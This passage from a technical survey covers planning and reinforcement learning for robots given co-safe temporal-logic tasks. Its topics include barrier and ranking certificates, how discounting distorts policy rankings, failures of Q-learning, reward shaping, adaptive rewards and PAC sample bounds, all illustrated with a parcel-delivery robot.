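A planner can solve such problems with a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times that the robot takes each action in each state. Feyzabadi and Carpin (2015), in *Motion Planning with Safety Constraints and High-Level Task Specifications*, use this method with the roles reversed, minimising risk subject to a requirement on the task. Their simulated robot crosses a terrain map, where steep ground makes moves more likely to fail. The average path length must not exceed 140 steps, and the robot must visit regions of the map in a permitted order with probability at least 0.7. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average length was 122.5 and the robot met the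 ordering requirement 703 times. This success rate is close to the minimum of 0.7, as one would expect if a higher rate would have meant more risk. Because a planner may do no better than the required probability, a designer should set it to 0.7 only if a 30% failure rate is acceptable.

A stricter approach does not trade safety for task performance. The planner permits only actions that keep the system in a set of states from which it can stay safe, and optimises the task using those actions. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a learning method that, under certain conditions, converges to the best task performance among policies restricted in this way. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can impose the same restriction from outside the policy.

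Separate bounds on task completion and safety guarantee less than a single bound on achieving both in the same run. If a policy completes the task and stays safe with probability at least 0.9 each, it may do both in the same run with probability only 0.8, because the two kinds of failure can occur in different runs.

### What a proof looks like

The proof methods differ even for systems without randomness. To prove that a system stays safe, an engineer can use an invariant set, a set that contains the initial state and no unsafe states, and that the system cannot leave in one step. By induction, the system never leaves it. To prove that a system reaches its goal, the engineer can use a ranking function, which assigns each state a non-negative integer that decreases at every step until the system reaches the goal. The system must eventually reach the goal because a non-negative integer cannot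 keep decreasing forever.

Engineers often describe an invariant set with a barrier function h, which is zero or positive in the set and negative outside it. A common condition requires the controller to choose actions such that

h(next state) ≥ α · h(current state)

for some fixed α between 0 and 1. If h is the distance to the stairs in metres and α is 0.8, a robot 1 metre away may come no closer than 0.8 metres in one step. The distance may keep shrinking, but h never becomes negative. Mestres and colleagues extend this to random disturbances by requiring the inequality to hold with probability at least 1 − δ at each step, which gives the bound (1 − δ)^H.

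A different kind of barrier function bounds the probability of a violation directly. It assigns each state a nonnegative number B, which is at least 1 in unsafe states and whose expected value never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is at most the value of B in the initial state. For the parcel robot, B can be 1 on the stairs, 0.1 in the parcel room, 0.08 at the start and 0 everywhere else. The expected value of B never rises on either route, so the robot ends up on the stairs with probability at most 0.08.

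*Ranking and Repulsing Supermartingales for Reachability in Probabilistic Programs* (Takisaka, Oyabu and colleagues, 2018) derives this method from fixed points. Under the condition on B, one Bellman update raises none of its values, so B is an upper bound, as in optimistic value iteration. An upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state gives a lower bound on the probability of safety. For a co-safe task the designer needs a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal, as *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) points out, and reversing the inequality doesn't provide one. At the door where the robot can wait or go, the claim "the probability of getting through is at least 0.7" passes the reversed test even if false, because waiting preserves the value 0.7.

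Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a ranking function that assigns a whole number to each state with a positive claimed probability, with 0 at the goal. In every other such state, some action must both preserve or increase the claimed probability on average and have a chance of leading to a state with a smaller number. The claim of 0.7 at the door fails because only waiting preserves that value, and waiting never changes the state. The claim of 0.5 passes because going preserves that value and may lead to the goal. For the parcel robot, the proof consists of the probabilities 0.8 at the start and 1 in the parcel room and along the detour, and the number of steps left on that route, which falls from 11 to 0.

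A small, separate program can check these conditions state by state without relying on the software that found the policy. Chatterjee and colleagues proved such a checker correct and used it to certify the reference results of a standard benchmark collection. Checking the certificates also helped them find bugs in their implementation.

Discounting is another way to rule out endless waiting. Takisaka and colleagues require the claimed value of a state to be at most γ times the expected value at the next step, for some γ below 1. Waiting at the door forever then cannot justify a positive value. However, the bound is looser for slow tasks. With γ = 0.99, the best bound for the parcel robot's detour is 0.8 × 0.99¹¹, or about 0.72. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar effect in learning. Its discounted method never overestimates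 the set of states from which the system can succeed, a guarantee that the earlier method for safety alone did not have.

All these checks are simple once someone has found the function. For systems with continuous states, finding it is usually the hard part.

### The specifications side by side

The table compares a plain reaching task, a reaching task with a condition that must hold until the goal is reached, an invariant, and a task combined with permanent safety. The row on long runs assumes that each event in the formula has a fixed positive probability of occurring at every step.

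| | F goal | ¬unsafe U goal | G safe | F goal ∧ G safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Co-safe | Co-safe | Safety | Obligation |
| Can a finite run confirm it? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can a finite run refute it? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Probability over an unlimited run | 1 | The chance that the goal comes first | 0 | 0 |
| Correct solution of the Bellman equation | Least | Least | Greatest | Greatest to find where the robot can stay safe, then least to get there |
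| Effect of stopping value iteration early | Probability too low | Probability too low | Probability too high | Probability too low, if the planner has found the safe set exactly |
| Bad behaviour that still satisfies it | Harm before or after completion | Harm after completion | Doing nothing | Any harm that "safe" leaves out |
| Usual proof of a lower bound | Reachability values and a ranking function | Reachability values and a ranking function | Invariant set or barrier function | Proof of reaching a set, and an invariant for staying in it |

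## Learning to satisfy a co-safe formula from rewards

To compute the parcel robot's best policy, a planner needs to be given how often the room is locked and how often the corridor ends on the stairs. A robot in a new building has to learn these frequencies by trial and error. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual setting, in which the learner is given the states, the actions and the starting state but not the transition probabilities. It can try actions in a simulator and reset it to the starting state.

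The learner knows the formula and its DFA from the start, so it can track its state in the product MDP as it moves, without building the product.

### A reward of 1 for acceptance

The simplest reward is 1 when the DFA first accepts and 0 at every other step, so the designer does not have to decide how many points a delivery is worth. The total reward is 1 on runs that satisfy the formula and 0 on all others, so its expected value equals the satisfaction probability, which is 0.72 for the corridor and 0.8 for the detour.

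A co-safe task requires only a deterministic automaton and a single reward. Full LTL requires more, because a task such as an endless patrol has no final step at which to reward the robot. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a Büchi automaton with extra moves by which the agent guesses how the rest of the run will go. They give a small reward at every visit to an accepting state and discount at two different rates. The expected reward approaches the satisfaction probability only as both discount factors approach 1. Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2023), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, use an automaton with several accepting sets, and the run must keep visiting each of them.

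The classic learning algorithm is Q-learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for every product state s and action a, an estimate of the most reward the agent can expect after taking a in s. When the agent moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the algorithm updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The step size α controls how far the estimate moves, and the discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it never estimates the transition probabilities. With 10,000 product states and four actions, it stores 40,000 numbers, while a full table of transition probabilities could have 400 million entries.

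When γ is below 1, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The proof relies on the discount, which makes errors smaller each time they pass from one state to another. But the discount also changes which policy the agent learns.

### How discounting changes the ranking

With a discount factor γ, a run that first reaches the target at step k earns γ^k instead of 1, as Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. The expected return therefore depends on speed as well as reliability. Once the parcel robot holds the parcel, the corridor has an expected return of 0.9γ and the detour γ¹⁰.

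| Discount factor | Corridor | Detour | Route the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.810 | 0.349 | Corridor |
| 0.95 | 0.855 | 0.599 | Corridor |
| 0.98 | 0.882 | 0.817 | Corridor |
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.904 | Detour |
| None (1) | 0.900 | 1.000 | Detour |

The ranking is right only if γ exceeds 0.9^(1/9), or about 0.988. Raising the reward for a delivery from 1 to 100 doesn't help, because it multiplies both values by 100.

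In a finite MDP, a discount factor γ close enough to 1 yields a policy that maximizes the satisfaction probability. This is because there are finitely many deterministic policies on the product, and each one's discounted value approaches its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1. But how close γ must be depends on probabilities the robot has yet to learn. If the corridor led to the stairs only one time in a hundred, γ would have to exceed about 0.9989. Setting γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution slows learning because it weakens the effect that makes Q-learning converge.

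### No discounted reward works in every environment

Alur and colleagues prove that no choice of reward avoids this problem. They consider translations that take the states, actions, labels and specification and return a reward function and a discount factor. A translation preserves optimality if, for all transition probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification. No translation preserves optimality when the specification is to reach a goal, even if the reward may depend on the entire history of the run.

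Their counterexample has four states. From the start, the agent chooses between a direct action and an indirect one. The direct action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to a dead end. The indirect action leads to a waiting state, where the agent stays at each step with probability q and otherwise moves to the goal.

When p and q are both 1, the direct action always succeeds and the indirect one never does, so a correct reward has to favour the direct action by some margin. If q is instead just below 1, the indirect action succeeds with probability 1, since the agent eventually leaves the waiting state, but this usually takes so long that discounting leaves the action's expected reward almost unchanged. If p is also just below 1, the direct action can fail, but its expected reward barely changes and remains higher. The reward therefore favours an action that sometimes fails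 over one that succeeds with probability 1.

This error can occur without extreme values. With a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.99, p = 0.9 and q = 0.999, the direct action is worth 0.891 and the indirect one 0.089, although the indirect one is certain to succeed eventually. A larger γ would correct this case, but a q closer to 1 would then bring the error back.

The theorem applies only to discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues also show that long-run average reward does preserve optimality. The reward is 1 at every step after the task is complete, so the average is 1 if the run satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. But for "b holds infinitely often", they prove that no finite reward machine reading only the labels gives a correct average reward in every environment.

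However, average rewards are harder to learn from. Versions of Q-learning for them converge only under extra assumptions about the MDP. Palasamudram and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Le and colleagues that avoids these assumptions by solving a sequence of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. The method converges in theory, but Le and colleagues did not implement it.

### Why Q-learning without a discount can fail

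Setting γ to 1 makes the expected reward for acceptance equal to the satisfaction probability again, but the Bellman equation can then have many solutions, and Q-learning may converge to a wrong one.

In the earlier example, a robot at a door can wait or go, and going succeeds half the time. Suppose its first attempt succeeds. If each action's first update has a step size of 1, Q(go) becomes 1. When the robot next tries waiting, Q(wait) also becomes 1, because the robot is still at the door, where Q(go) is 1. Further attempts to go bring Q(go) down to about 0.5, but Q(wait) stays at 1, because each update moves it towards the larger of Q(wait) and Q(go), which is never less than Q(wait). The robot therefore learns to keep waiting and never goes through the door.

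More data cannot correct this error. Bozkurt and colleagues note that in the extreme case, where all values start at 1, Q-learning cannot lower any of them if end components are present. Starting from 0 is safer, but the door example shows that one lucky attempt is enough to cause the same problem.

The failure requires an end component, a part of the MDP where the agent can stay for ever. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that undiscounted Q-learning converges if there are no end components apart from final states, whose values the learner holds fixed at 1 or 0. Every run then ends with probability 1, whatever the agent does. For each state, let T be the longest expected time to the end under any policy. If the algorithm measures the error in each state relative to T, an exact Bellman update shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least

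1 − 1 / (largest T)

so the time limit built into the environment does the work of a discount factor. In the parcel task, T is largest in the parcel room, where the detour takes 10 steps, and the factor is 0.9. The learner does not need to know this number. It does need to know that the stairs and the locked room are final.

Most buildings violate the condition. Chang and Bansal suggest first merging each end component into a single state, as planners do, but a learner can't do this until it has found out which transitions are possible. In their tests, they merged the components before training, for three of nine standard benchmarks, and they name learning in arbitrary MDPs as the most pressing next step.

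Their better version stores each episode and applies the updates in reverse order. It converged on all nine benchmarks. On the six where the best probability is 1, it needed between 5 and 215 samples, partly because the first update of an entry copies the next state's value. One successful episode therefore sets every new entry along its path to 1, which happens to be correct. On a benchmark where the best probability is 0.5, the method needed about ten million samples to bring the error below 0.01.

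Chang and Bansal compare this with the model-based method of Palasamudram and colleagues, which estimates transition probabilities and works in stages. At stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2^k, and it tightens its error and confidence limits on the same schedule. With probability 1, it eventually returns only optimal policies, but the user cannot tell when it has reached that stage. It kept the error below 0.01 on two of the nine benchmarks within 36 hours. That comparison measures how accurately each method estimates the best probability, not how soon it finds a good policy. Palasamudram and colleagues found that their policies typically reached their final quality by stage 2, although on one benchmark the bounds on the value only began to close around stage 16.

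### Exact policy iteration with a clamp set

Xuan and Wang's method learns the undiscounted probability of satisfying the formula even when there are end components. It uses discounting only to find the states from which the current policy has no chance of success, then compares actions without discounting.

Under a fixed deterministic policy on the product, some sets of states may be traps, meaning that the robot never leaves them and they contain no accepting state. The true value in a trap is 0, but without a discount any constant solves the Bellman equation there. With a discount, the equation has a single solution, which is 0 at exactly the states from which the policy never succeeds. Xuan and Wang call this set the clamp set. Discounting distorts the other values but never turns a positive value into zero, so discounted values can identify the clamp set even when they rank policies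 wrongly.

The algorithm starts with any deterministic policy and repeats five steps:

1. Run the policy and learn its discounted values, with the value 1 at the target. After each move from s to s′, update V(s) ← (1 − α) · V(s) + α · γ · V(s′).
2. Put every state whose discounted value is at most a small threshold ε into the clamp set, and fix its value at 0.
3. Learn the values of the remaining states again with the same update, but with γ = 1.
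4. For every state and action, draw a number of next states from the simulator and average their values. This gives the value of taking that action once and then following the current policy.
5. In each state, switch to the best action if its value exceeds that of the current action by more than a margin δ. Stop if no action changes.

Suppose the initial policy is to wait at the door. Its discounted value is 0, so the algorithm clamps the state's value to 0. Going is worth 0.5, so the policy changes to "go". In the next round, the discounted value is positive, so the state is no longer clamped and its undiscounted value is 0.5. Waiting once and then going is also worth 0.5, which is not an improvement, so the algorithm keeps "go" and stops. If it broke ties the other way, it would return to waiting forever.

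#### What the theorems guarantee

If the discounted learning converges, the estimated clamp set eventually contains every state with value 0, and only those states if ε is smaller than the smallest positive discounted value. Once the set is correct, the undiscounted equation has a unique solution. The learned values then converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, provided the step sizes are suitable and the learner repeatedly visits every state outside the clamp set.

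Xuan and Wang then prove that switching actions never lowers the probability of success from any state and raises it from at least one. The main risk is that the new actions create a new trap. Suppose they did. At a state in the trap with the highest value under the old policy, a changed action would have to lead to higher values on average, but no state in the trap has a higher value. The action there is therefore unchanged, and all its possible next states have the same value, so the argument applies to them too. This means the trap already existed under the old policy and its states were already in the clamp set.

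Because every change is an improvement, no policy occurs twice. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so the algorithm must stop, and it stops at an optimal one. This theorem assumes that δ is 0 and that the action values in step 4 are exact, which no finite number of samples can ensure. For sampled values, Xuan and Wang state only that if the sampling errors stay below δ/2, the algorithm stops with high probability at a policy that no single change of action would improve by more than 2δ. Many losses of this size could add up over a long task.

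The condition on ε also involves unknown probabilities, but it is much easier to meet than the condition for ranking policies by discounted reward. For the parcel robot and ε = 0.001, any γ above about 0.545 separates the hopeless states from the others, whereas ranking the two routes correctly requires 0.988. The condition can still fail on long tasks. With γ = 0.95, a state 135 steps from the goal has a discounted value below 0.001 even if success is certain, so the algorithm would treat it as hopeless. Raising γ solves this but slows learning in the first step.

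#### The grid-world test

The test environment is a grid of 20 cells, nine of them traps. The robot has to visit A and then B, F (A ∧ F B), and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise to one side. The product has 60 states. Xuan and Wang designed the grid so that discounting with γ = 0.95 would be badly misleading:

| Policy | Probability of completing the task | Discounted value |
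|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| A faster, riskier one | 0.675 | 0.404 |

A learner that maximised the discounted reward would give the worse policy a value more than twenty times that of the better one. The new method stopped after seven improvements at an optimal policy, which satisfies the formula with probability 0.780. Each round used 8,000 discounted updates, 30,000 undiscounted updates and 10,000 samples for comparing actions. The learned values were always within 0.018 of the exact ones, and the final clamp set was correct.

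The theorem does not quite cover the experiment, which used a constant step size of 0.05 and sampled action values. The experiment is also a single small example, with no comparison against other learning methods. The algorithm stores a separate value for each state and evaluates every new policy from scratch. It also needs a simulator that can sample any action in any state, which a physical robot cannot do on demand.

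### Rewards for partial progress

An agent that receives a reward of 1 only on acceptance learns nothing from it until it first completes the task by chance. Kwon and colleagues note that learning from such sparse rewards may take hundreds of thousands of episodes. Learning can be slow even when the agent succeeds often. On a benchmark with a goal 76 steps away, the plain version of Chang and Bansal's algorithm still estimated the start state's value as 0 instead of 1 after 280 million samples, although every episode reached the goal. The value of reaching the goal propagated back only one state per episode, and old estimates diluted it along the way.

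The automaton offers a remedy because it shows when the robot has completed part of the task, so a designer could give a bonus for each part. But *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which runs it prefers. Suppose one policy always picks up the parcel but delivers it only half the time, while another picks it up with probability 0.7 and then always delivers it. With 1 point for each stage, the first policy earns 1.5 on average and the second 1.4, although the second delivers more parcels.

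Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives each state a number, and adds

γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for every move from s to s′. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, a result that *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reviews along with later extensions. *TACO* (2026) gives the short argument for tasks that end. When the additions are summed over a run, each potential cancels against the next. If the final state has potential 0, only −Φ of the initial state remains, and this is the same for every policy.

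For a co-safe task, the potential can depend on the DFA state and be higher for states nearer acceptance. *RLAF* (2025) uses a method of this kind for comparison. Suppose the state "parcel held" has potential 0.5, all other DFA states have potential 0, and γ is 1. The parcel robot gains 0.5 when it picks up the parcel and loses 0.5 when it delivers the parcel or steps on the stairs. A successful run still earns 1 in total, and a run that ends in a fall on the stairs still earns 0, but the robot gets useful feedback much earlier.

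The bonus cancels out only if the run ends. If the only route were a corridor that worked 40 percent of the time, a robot that stayed in the parcel room forever would keep its 0.5 bonus, while one that took the corridor would earn 0.4 on average. Without a discount, the designer must therefore make sure that every episode ends and take back the bonus when it does, including at a time limit.

Shaping also preserves any flaws in the original reward. With γ = 0.95, the parcel robot prefers the corridor with or without a potential. The theorem does not guarantee faster learning either. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on learning under safety requirements, tested potentials based on the distance between automaton states. It reports that they made training less stable and that one learner ended up with a policy that earned no reward.

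### Adaptive reward design

In a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Kwon and colleagues instead reward progress directly and adjust the rewards during training if the agent gets stuck. The basic reward for a move is the progress it makes, measured as Lacerda and colleagues do in planning, using each DFA state's distance to acceptance.

Their example is the two-flag task, with the yellow flag forbidden. The distance is 2 at the start, 1 with one flag, 0 with both, and 15 after touching yellow. Episodes last at most 25 steps, moves are reliable, and γ is 0.9. Three policies show what can go wrong:

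| Policy | Basic reward | With a penalty for standing still | After one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, then time runs out | 0.39 | −1.15 | 0.39 |
| Orange after 16 steps, blue after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 | 13.85 |
| Yellow flag after 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |

The basic reward favours the nearby blue flag, even though going there leaves the agent no time to finish. The second version, the hybrid reward, also penalises the agent for every step on which the automaton state does not change. This makes matters worse, because the best policy is now to run into the yellow flag, which ends the episode and the penalties.

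The adaptive method checks the success rate after every N episodes. If the rate is below a chosen threshold, the method finds the DFA state closest to acceptance that the current policy can reach. It then adds a large number θ to the distance of that state and of all states at least as far from acceptance. The differences in distance among these states stay the same, but moving from one of them to any of the remaining, closer states now earns θ more.

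In the example, the agent first learns to collect the blue flag and stop. With θ = 100, the update raises the distance after collecting one flag from 1 to 101, so collecting the second flag earns 101 instead of 1. The policy that completes the task now has by far the highest return. An adaptive version of the hybrid reward also divides the weight of the penalty by θ at each update. Under this reward, the completing policy again has the highest return, 12.97.

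#### Progress is not probability

Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a large enough θ, finitely many updates lead to a reward with an optimal policy that makes the best possible progress. They define a policy's progress as the DFA state closest to acceptance that the policy has any chance of reaching, so a policy that completes the task once in a thousand runs counts as making full progress. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes the theorem as a result about the method's own criterion, not as a proof that the method preserves the optimal policy for a separate task reward.

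The parcel robot shows the difference. With γ = 0.95, the basic progress reward favours the corridor, where the robot delivers the parcel with probability 0.72. If the designer wants a success rate of 0.75, the method updates the distances. The corridor policy already reaches acceptance on some runs, so the update adds θ to every distance, including that of the accepting state. The differences between distances stay the same, and so do the rewards. The robot will keep taking the corridor however many updates follow.

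The theorem also does not specify how large θ must be. The bound in the proof grows as the successful run becomes less likely or longer, so a designer cannot calculate it without knowing the environment.

#### Experiments

Kwon and colleagues tested the method in two grid worlds (an office and a taxi task), a continuous world of moving coloured balls, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six joints. Each environment had one version with reliable actions, one with noisy actions, and one in which part of the task was impossible. The baselines included three methods based on reward machines, automata that output rewards. The first learns separate values for each automaton state, the second also uses every move to work out what would have happened in the other automaton states, and the third learns a separate skill for each step of the task. All three used potential-based shaping.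 A simpler baseline gave a reward of 1 for any move that reduced the distance to acceptance.

Over ten trials per method, the adaptive rewards generally led to better policies sooner. With reliable actions, the agents reached a success rate of 1 in most environments. The advantage was clearest where the full task was impossible. The adaptive agents still learned to complete the feasible parts, while the reward-machine methods learned little. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to potentials that gave the same value to completing part of the task and hitting an obstacle. The simple baseline did about as well as the adaptive rewards on HalfCheetah, where all parts of the task are equally long, but was usually the worst elsewhere.

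One of the two measures in these tests gave a point for each completed part of the task, which is close to what the adaptive rewards encourage. The other, success rate, is more relevant to a co-safe formula, and it fell when actions were noisy. In the noisy office, two of the reward-machine methods did better than the adaptive one. The adaptive agent seems to have gone to the nearest coffee machine, which left it with a longer route for the rest of the task.

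In the tests of θ, values of 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 all worked. Frequent updates helped when the task was impossible, while longer intervals helped on feasible tasks by giving the agent time to explore. The choice of interval therefore depends on whether the task is feasible, which the designer may not know.

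## What a finite amount of experience can guarantee

The learning methods in the previous section improve as the robot gains experience, but a designer has to decide when to stop training. For most temporal formulas, including the simplest co-safe ones, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to find a nearly optimal policy whatever the building is like.

### The learnability theorem

A PAC algorithm here must come within ε of the best satisfaction probability with confidence at least 1 − δ, for any ε and δ the user chooses. Yang and colleagues call a formula PAC-learnable if a single algorithm achieves this in every finite MDP, using a number of samples (observed transitions) polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The number must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them.

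"On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives" proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. F goal is therefore not PAC-learnable, even though it is one of the simplest co-safe tasks, and neither is the invariant G safe. This remains true even if the learner has a simulator that lets it try any action in any state.

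Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm works for all safety specifications, and that none works for all reaching tasks. Their result left open whether a PAC algorithm might exist for particular formulas. Yang and colleagues proved that none exists for any formula that is not finitary.

### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses a pair of mirrored MDPs. Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two stiff doors, one leading to the delivery point and the other to the stairs. At each step it must push one of the doors, which opens with probability p. Once through a door, the robot can never come back. The delivery point is behind the left door in building 1 and behind the right door in building 2, and the buildings are otherwise identical. In both, a robot that always pushes the correct door delivers with probability 1.

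If ε is below 0.5, no policy can be within ε of the optimum in both buildings. A door eventually opens with probability 1, and at that moment the robot is pushing either the left door or the right one. Either choice succeeds in one building and fails in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1 and cannot both exceed 0.5.

If no door opened during training, the learner's data look the same in both buildings, so in at least one of them the learner has at least a 1/2 chance of returning a bad policy.

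If the learner takes N samples, the probability that no door opens is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. In the less favourable building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC algorithm must keep this at or below δ, which gives (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ 2δ, or

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

For δ = 0.05, the smallest possible numbers of samples are:

| Chance p that a push opens the door | Samples needed |
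|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.0001 | 23,025 |

Since the designer doesn't know p, no choice of N is guaranteed to be large enough. For example, 1,000 samples are enough at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.0001 the learner fails in one of the buildings with probability at least 0.45. Accepting a larger error ε does not help, because the bound is the same for every ε below 0.5.

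A robot could instead keep pushing until a door opens, and the open door would identify the building. But nobody can say in advance how long this will take, and if both doors were permanently locked, the robot would never stop.

The same pair of buildings is also a counterexample for the invariant G ¬u, "never set foot on the stairs". Every run ends at the delivery point or on the stairs with probability 1, so avoiding the stairs for ever amounts to choosing the correct door.

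For other formulas, Yang and colleagues change the labels. An endless run of empty labels violates the parcel formula, but after any number of them the robot could still satisfy it by producing {p} and then {d}. They would therefore use empty labels in the lobby and behind the wrong door, and put {p} and {d} behind the correct one. For a formula that is not co-safe, they start from a satisfying run that, after any number of steps, could still continue in a way that violates the formula. They prove that every formula outside the finitary class has a run of at least one of these two types.

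### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, each pairing one of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with one of three learning rules (Q-learning and two related methods). They used two tasks, reaching the goal in an MDP like the lobby and reaching a goal in a grid world. For each algorithm and task, they tried 105 settings, with 21 sample sizes for each of five transition probabilities. In the first task, p ranged from 0.1 to 0.001 and the sample size from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each setting to estimate how often the algorithm returned a policy within 0.1 of the optimum.

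In the results shown for the first task, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but it rose later for smaller p. The other algorithms and the grid world gave similar results. Yang and colleagues then compared the number of samples needed to reach a rate of 0.9, which they describe as growing exponentially as p decreases.

Their lower bound grows more slowly than that, roughly like 1/p, because log(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. At a success rate of 0.9, it rises from 16 samples at p = 0.1 to 1,609 at p = 0.001, so dividing p by 100 multiplies the bound by about 100. The paper may call the growth exponential because each value of p it tested was about a third of the one before. With that spacing, growth like 1/p multiplies the number of samples by about the same factor at every step, which looks exponential if one counts the steps. The theorem only requires the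 number of samples to grow without limit.

### Setting a deadline

The theorem also says that finitary formulas are learnable, so a designer can get a PAC guarantee by adding a deadline. The DFA of a finitary formula reaches its verdict within some number of steps H. The learner can therefore treat the task as an episode of H steps with a reward of 1 for acceptance and no discount. Yang and colleagues apply an existing algorithm for such episodes, which needs at most about

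(|S|·|A|·H³/ε² + |S|²·|A|·H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples. Here |S| is the number of product states and |A| the number of actions, and the expression leaves out constants and some logarithmic factors. It contains no transition probability.

The two-door example shows how a deadline makes such a guarantee possible. Suppose the robot must deliver within 100 steps, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. If p is below about 0.00105, the correct door opens before the deadline with probability below 0.1, so every policy is within 0.1 of the best one. If p is larger, 2,186 pushes reveal the correct door with probability at least 0.9. A learner that guesses at random when no door has opened then fails with probability at most 0.05. So 2,186 samples are enough for every p, because when p is too small for them to reveal the correct door reliably, the choice of door changes the probability of success by less than ε.

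*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, uses fixed-length episodes as its standard model. A deadline is part of the task for a robot whose battery lasts an hour, but imposing one on a task that has none can change which policy is best. The parcel robot needs 11 steps to deliver by the detour, so with a deadline of 10 steps the corridor becomes optimal, with a success probability of 0.72. A very long deadline avoids this problem but makes the bound much larger, since doubling H multiplies its two terms by 8 and 16.

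### Assuming a smallest transition probability

A designer who wants to keep F goal without a deadline can assume that every possible transition has probability at least p_min, where p_min is known. In the lobby, this assumption lets the designer calculate the bound on N.

In a general MDP, the assumption lets the learner recognise when it is stuck. A door that has stayed shut for n pushes may be locked or merely stiff. If it can open at all, the probability that all n pushes fail is at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Palasamudram and colleagues use this to decide when a set of states is an end component, requiring

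n ≥ log δ / log(1 − p_min)

attempts at each action that seems to stay inside the set. For p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 299 attempts.

Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) describe their algorithm in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* as the first practical statistical model checking algorithm with PAC guarantees for MDPs. Earlier methods with such guarantees could take longer than the age of the universe for a handful of states, while theirs often gave reasonably precise results within minutes.

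The algorithm computes a lower and an upper bound on the success probability from cautious estimates. Suppose the parcel robot has tried the corridor 1,000 times and delivered 900 parcels. By a standard inequality, each estimated probability is within 0.043 of the true value at 95 percent confidence. The algorithm subtracts this margin from both estimates, leaving 0.857 for delivery and 0.057 for the stairs. The remaining 0.086 could belong to either outcome, so the algorithm counts it as failure for the lower bound, 0.857, and as success for the upper bound, 0.943. It carries such bounds through the whole model, much as interval iteration does when the probabilities are known, and merges the end components it has found.

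The guarantee depends on p_min being a true lower bound on the transition probabilities. If the designer declares 0.01 but a door opens on average only once in 1,000 pushes, a learner that stops after 299 straight failures will wrongly classify the door as locked with probability 0.74. On a physical robot, the designer is least likely to know about the rarest transitions.

Even with a correct and fairly large p_min, the learner may need a very long time to reach the goal. Suppose a robot must make 20 successful moves in a row, each with probability 1/2, and any failure sends it back to the start. It reaches the goal with probability 1, but needs about 2.1 million steps on average. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) gives a worst-case bound of (1/p_min)^|S| on the expected time to reach the goal, which grows exponentially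 with the number of states.

### Assuming a time to reach the goal

A designer may have a better idea of how long the task should take than of how unlikely the rarest event is. A 2014 algorithm by Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu uses the number of steps the system needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, sometimes called its mixing time, and also requires a list of the possible transitions. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* instead uses a "recurrence time", which measures how quickly a policy converges to satisfying the formula. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in this time and the other parameters, and it also covers tasks such as endless patrol.

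For reaching tasks, Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024) introduced the expected conditional distance (ECD) in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*. A policy's ECD is the average number of steps it takes to reach the goal, and an MDP's ECD is the smallest value among its optimal policies. They count a run that never reaches the goal as 0 steps, while Asadi and colleagues' newer definition averages over successful runs only. The parcel robot's detour takes 11 steps and succeeds with probability 0.8, so its ECD is 8.8 by the older definition and 11 by the newer one.

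#### From a distance to a horizon

A known limit L on the ECD turns a task without a deadline into one with a deadline. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity with mean L exceeds L/c with probability at most c. If successful runs take L steps on average, at most a fraction ε/2 of them take longer than 2L/ε steps. Asadi and colleagues therefore use the horizon

H = 2(L + 1)/ε

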